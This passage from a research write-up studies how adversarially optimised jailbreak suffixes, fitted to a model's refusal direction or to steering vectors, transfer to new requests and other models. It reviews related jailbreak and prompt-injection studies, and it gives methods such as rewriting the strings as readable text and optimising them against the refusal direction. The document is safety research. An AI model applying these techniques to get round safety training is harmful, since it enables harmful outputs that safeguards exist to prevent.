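| Gemma-2-2B | 45.5% | 31.8% | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.5% | 59.1% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.4% | 36.4% | 65% | 60% | 50% |

The rates on new requests range from 30 to 60 per cent, not much below the 35 to 65 per cent on training requests. The strings worked on at most two fewer requests out of 20 when the categories were unfamiliar, so they don't seem to depend much on the subject.

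Gemma's universal string also got compliant answers to 10 of its 22 training requests. Strings fitted separately to each request got 6, and adding the refusal vector directly got 11. The universal string may have done better than the separate strings because its loss penalises effects that differ between requests, while a string that takes one request off topic may do well in a search on that request alone. The difference of four requests could also be luck.

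### From one model to another

Akar then tested the same universal strings on other models from the same developer. The German tests reused the 20 training questions, and the refusal tests reused the training requests from each set.

| String found on | Tried on | German answers | HarmBench rate, 22 categories | HarmBench rate, four categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-1.1-2B | 65% | 9.1% | 5% |
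| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 95% | 31.8% | 40% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 60% | 9.1% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B | 95% | 4.5% | 10% |

The German results range from almost complete success to almost complete failure. The strings did worse on the two larger models, but two cases are too few to establish a rule about size.

For refusal, most of the rates in the table are not evidence of any effect. Akar's four main models complied with 4.5 to 13.6 per cent of requests without an optimised string, and seven of the ten rates are within or below that range. Qwen2.5-1.5B has the highest rates, but Winninger and colleagues concluded that almost any added string might break that model. The phrase-avoidance rates fell as well. With the string trained on 22 categories, only one of Gemma-2-9B's 22 answers avoided the stock refusals. The strings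 usually stopped the source models from refusing but often failed to get a useful answer, whereas most of the other models kept refusing.

A steering vector is specific to one model. Two models can represent German along different directions, and their activations may not have the same number of dimensions, so Gemma-2-2B's German vector has no meaning in Gemma-2-9B. Only the text of the string can be transferred between them. For the string to work, the new model has to turn it into a change along its own German direction, and this change has to affect the output. Activation-to-behaviour transfer on Gemma-2-2B doesn't provide evidence about either step in Gemma-2-9B, because the search used only the smaller model's weights.

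Akar counted German answers on the other models but did not measure their activations, so it is unclear whether the string failed to move Gemma-2-9B's activations toward German or moved them without making the model answer in German. Building a German vector for that model and measuring how far the string moves activations along it would show which happened.

The search also tends to select strings that exploit peculiarities of the source model. Suppose a string's push towards German is the sum of an effect of its meaning, which is the same in all models, and an effect of accidents in a particular model's weights. A plain request for German gets 2 from its meaning and 0 from accidents in either of two models. A gibberish string gets 0.5 from its meaning, plus 2 from accidents in the source model and −0.5 from accidents in the other model. The search selects the gibberish because its total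 push on the source model is 2.5, compared with 2 for the plain request. On the other model, the gibberish has a total push of 0, while the plain request still has 2.

Training on more prompts would not remove this bias, because the source model's weights are the same for every prompt. Zou and colleagues therefore also summed the losses from several models. An activation-only search could do the same, using a separate steering vector for each model, but the gradients are simple to add only when the models share a tokenizer.

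### Rewriting the string as readable text

If meaning is what models share, a readable string should work on more of them. Akar tested a version of the universal search that pauses after 125 steps, has a larger language model rewrite the string as coherent text of the same length, and then continues from the rewritten string for another 125 steps.

Rewriting made the German string much more effective. On new questions, Gemma-2-2B produced German 73.3 per cent of the time with the original string, 96.7 per cent with GPT-5.5's rewrite and 83.3 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B's. Each rewrite also produced German on 83.3 per cent of questions on Gemma-1.1-2B and on all questions on Gemma-2-9B, where the original string had reached 5 per cent.

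In the cross-model tests, Akar tried the original strings on the 20 training questions and the rewritten strings on the 30 new ones. This makes the smaller gain on Gemma-1.1-2B, from 65 to 83.3 per cent, hard to interpret. The difference in questions can't explain the larger gain, from one German answer in 20 to 30 in 30, especially as Akar considers the training questions easier.

The gain probably arises because a readable instruction carries meaning that other models share. Akar's results don't prove this, because the search after the rewrite has no term for readability and can make up to 125 swaps in a string of about twenty tokens, enough to turn the text back into gibberish. When Akar rewrote the string only once, at the end, GPT-5.5's version produced German 70 per cent of the time for Gemma-2-2B, and Llama-3.1-8B's version never did. The steps after the rewrite must therefore matter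 too, at least when the weaker model does the rewriting.

Akar suggests that the rewrite may also restart the search from a better place. The rewrite sharply raised the loss, which then fell to about the same level as in a search without a rewrite. So one string can work on far more models than another even if it matches the source model's activations no better.

Giving Gemma-2-9B an ordinary request to answer in German would be a useful control. If the rewritten string is essentially such a request, its perfect score is mainly evidence that the larger model follows instructions. The activation target would have helped to find the instruction, but the string could work on the larger model for the same reason as any other request.

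For refusal, rewriting the strings gave no consistent gain. Gemma's HarmBench rate on new requests from the 22 categories stayed at 31.8 per cent when GPT-5.5 rewrote the strings and fell to 22.7 per cent when Llama-3.1-8B did. In the test with four categories, GPT-5.5's rewrite cut the rate on new requests from 30 to 15 per cent, even though 90 per cent of the answers contained no stock refusal. On other models, the rate with rewritten strings never exceeded 10 per cent.

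Akar thinks German is easier to express in coherent text than the refusal vector's effect. Safety training is probably a further obstacle. Models are trained to follow an instruction to write in German but to resist instructions to ignore their safety rules, so even if every model understood a readable version of the refusal string, most might reject it.

### The claims from 2023 and later tests

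The idea that gibberish strings work across models comes mainly from a paper by Zou and colleagues, who trained suffixes with an output loss on two to four Vicuna and Guanaco models and tested them on commercial models of the time. A suffix trained on all four succeeded on 47.4 per cent of 388 requests with GPT-3.5, 29.1 per cent with GPT-4 and 1.8 per cent with Claude 2. The paper's higher figures, such as 86.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, come from counting a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked.

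Zou and colleagues suggested that the strings succeeded on GPT models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. If so, the models may have shared some of the quirks that the search exploited, and the result is weaker evidence that the strings would work on unrelated models.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the searches and tested the strings on 13 open models. They reproduced the success on GPT-3.5 but found little effect on GPT-4. Some open models without preference training (training on comparisons between better and worse answers) were vulnerable, but the strings almost never worked on models with it. The average increase in harmful answers was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one Starling model. Strings also did not transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat.

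Part of that failure comes from the searches. Strings fitted to Llama-2-13B-Chat raised the rate of harmful answers on that model by only 4 percentage points, so there was little effect to carry over. Meade and colleagues also judged answers with a safety classifier, whereas Zou and colleagues matched phrases. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG does not reliably find transferable strings, not that none exist.

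Output-fitted strings transferred much better to new requests than to other models. On several models aligned only by imitating example answers, strings trained on 25 requests also worked on hate speech and controversial topics, which were not in the training set. Akar's refusal strings showed the same pattern, keeping most of their effect on new requests but losing it on most other models.

A string's success can depend more on the model it is tried on than on the model it was fitted to. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, fitted strings to each of five models and tried them on the other four, counting a success if the string worked when placed either before or after the request. Strings fitted to other models succeeded on at most 1 per cent of requests to Llama-2-7B, but on 52 to 73 per cent of requests to Vicuna-7B.

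Newer evidence comes from prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, placed GCG tokens around a readable instruction and fitted them to Qwen3-4B. They then tested the strings on seven other models, using only tasks on which the attack had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B:

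| Model | Fitted to one task | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The universal strings did worse than the single-task strings on the source model, Qwen3-4B, but better on the larger Qwen models. Training on many tasks may therefore make strings less dependent on peculiarities of the source model, as well as on those of a single prompt. But choosing tasks by their success on Qwen3-4B probably inflates the success rates on that model, and some of the success on other Qwen models may come from the readable instruction in the middle.

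### Does a lower loss make a string less general?

Zou and colleagues found that the strings' success rate on commercial models rose during the first half of a 500-step search and then began to fall, while the loss on the source models used in the search flattened out. They took this as a sign of overfitting, in which further steps improve the string only for the source models.

*AnchorRep* (2026), a paper on defending models against transferred attacks, reports a similar pattern across prompts. It tested 15 GCG suffixes from five models on requests they had not been fitted to. Suffixes with a final loss of at least 1.5, which would normally count as failed searches, succeeded 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 46.3 per cent for those with a low loss. The paper suggests this happens because a long search fits the suffix to the exact tokens of its source prompt.

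The sample is 15 suffixes from five models, so the high losses may come mostly from models that are hard to attack, and strings from those models may be more general for other reasons. Stopping very early does not work well either, since suffixes from a 10-step search worked on only 30 per cent of new requests. A more informative test would be to save the string at several points in each search and try every version on the same new prompts.

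### What do strings that work on other requests have in common?

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) investigated this on a much larger scale in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it had not been fitted to, making 990,000 combinations on each of four models.

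They describe each combination by three numbers. If $r$ is the refusal direction, $h$ the activation at the end of the plain prompt and $h_s$ the activation with the suffix, these are:

- **refusal connectivity**, $h \cdot r$, which measures how strongly the plain request activates the refusal direction;
- **suffix push**, $h \cdot r - h_s \cdot r$, which measures how far the suffix moves the activation away from refusal;
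- **orthogonal shift**, the length of the part of $h_s - h$ at right angles to $r$.

The researchers used logistic regression to predict whether a suffix would work from all three numbers together. They rescaled each number to have a standard deviation of 1, so that the coefficients are comparable:

| Model | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
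| Vicuna-13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 |

A coefficient of 3.05 means that one more standard deviation of push multiplies the odds of success by about 21, which would raise a combination's chance of success from 5 to 53 per cent. Push was the strongest predictor in every model except Vicuna, where how strongly the plain request activated refusal was a stronger one. The orthogonal shift had a smaller effect that differed in sign between models. How similar the old and new requests were in meaning predicted little, which is consistent with Akar's finding that strings worked on unfamiliar categories of harm.

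These results support using the refusal direction as a search target, but they don't show that push alone is enough, because every suffix came from a search with an output loss. Ball and colleagues tested the effect of push more directly on Llama-3.2-1B by adding a term to the output loss that rewarded it. The success rate over 40,000 combinations rose from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent with the best of six weights for that term, but fell with two of the others. More push can therefore cause more success, but the effect was small, and weighting push too heavily lowered the success rate.

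Ball and colleagues also tried suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B on Qwen2.5-3B and vice versa. The Llama suffixes worked much more often on Qwen than the Qwen suffixes did on Llama. Push again predicted whether the Llama suffixes succeeded, with a coefficient of 1.34, but too few Qwen suffixes succeeded to find any clear predictor. A suffix with enough push to overcome strong refusal training may have more than enough for a model with weaker training, while a suffix with just enough for the weaker model would fail on the stronger one.
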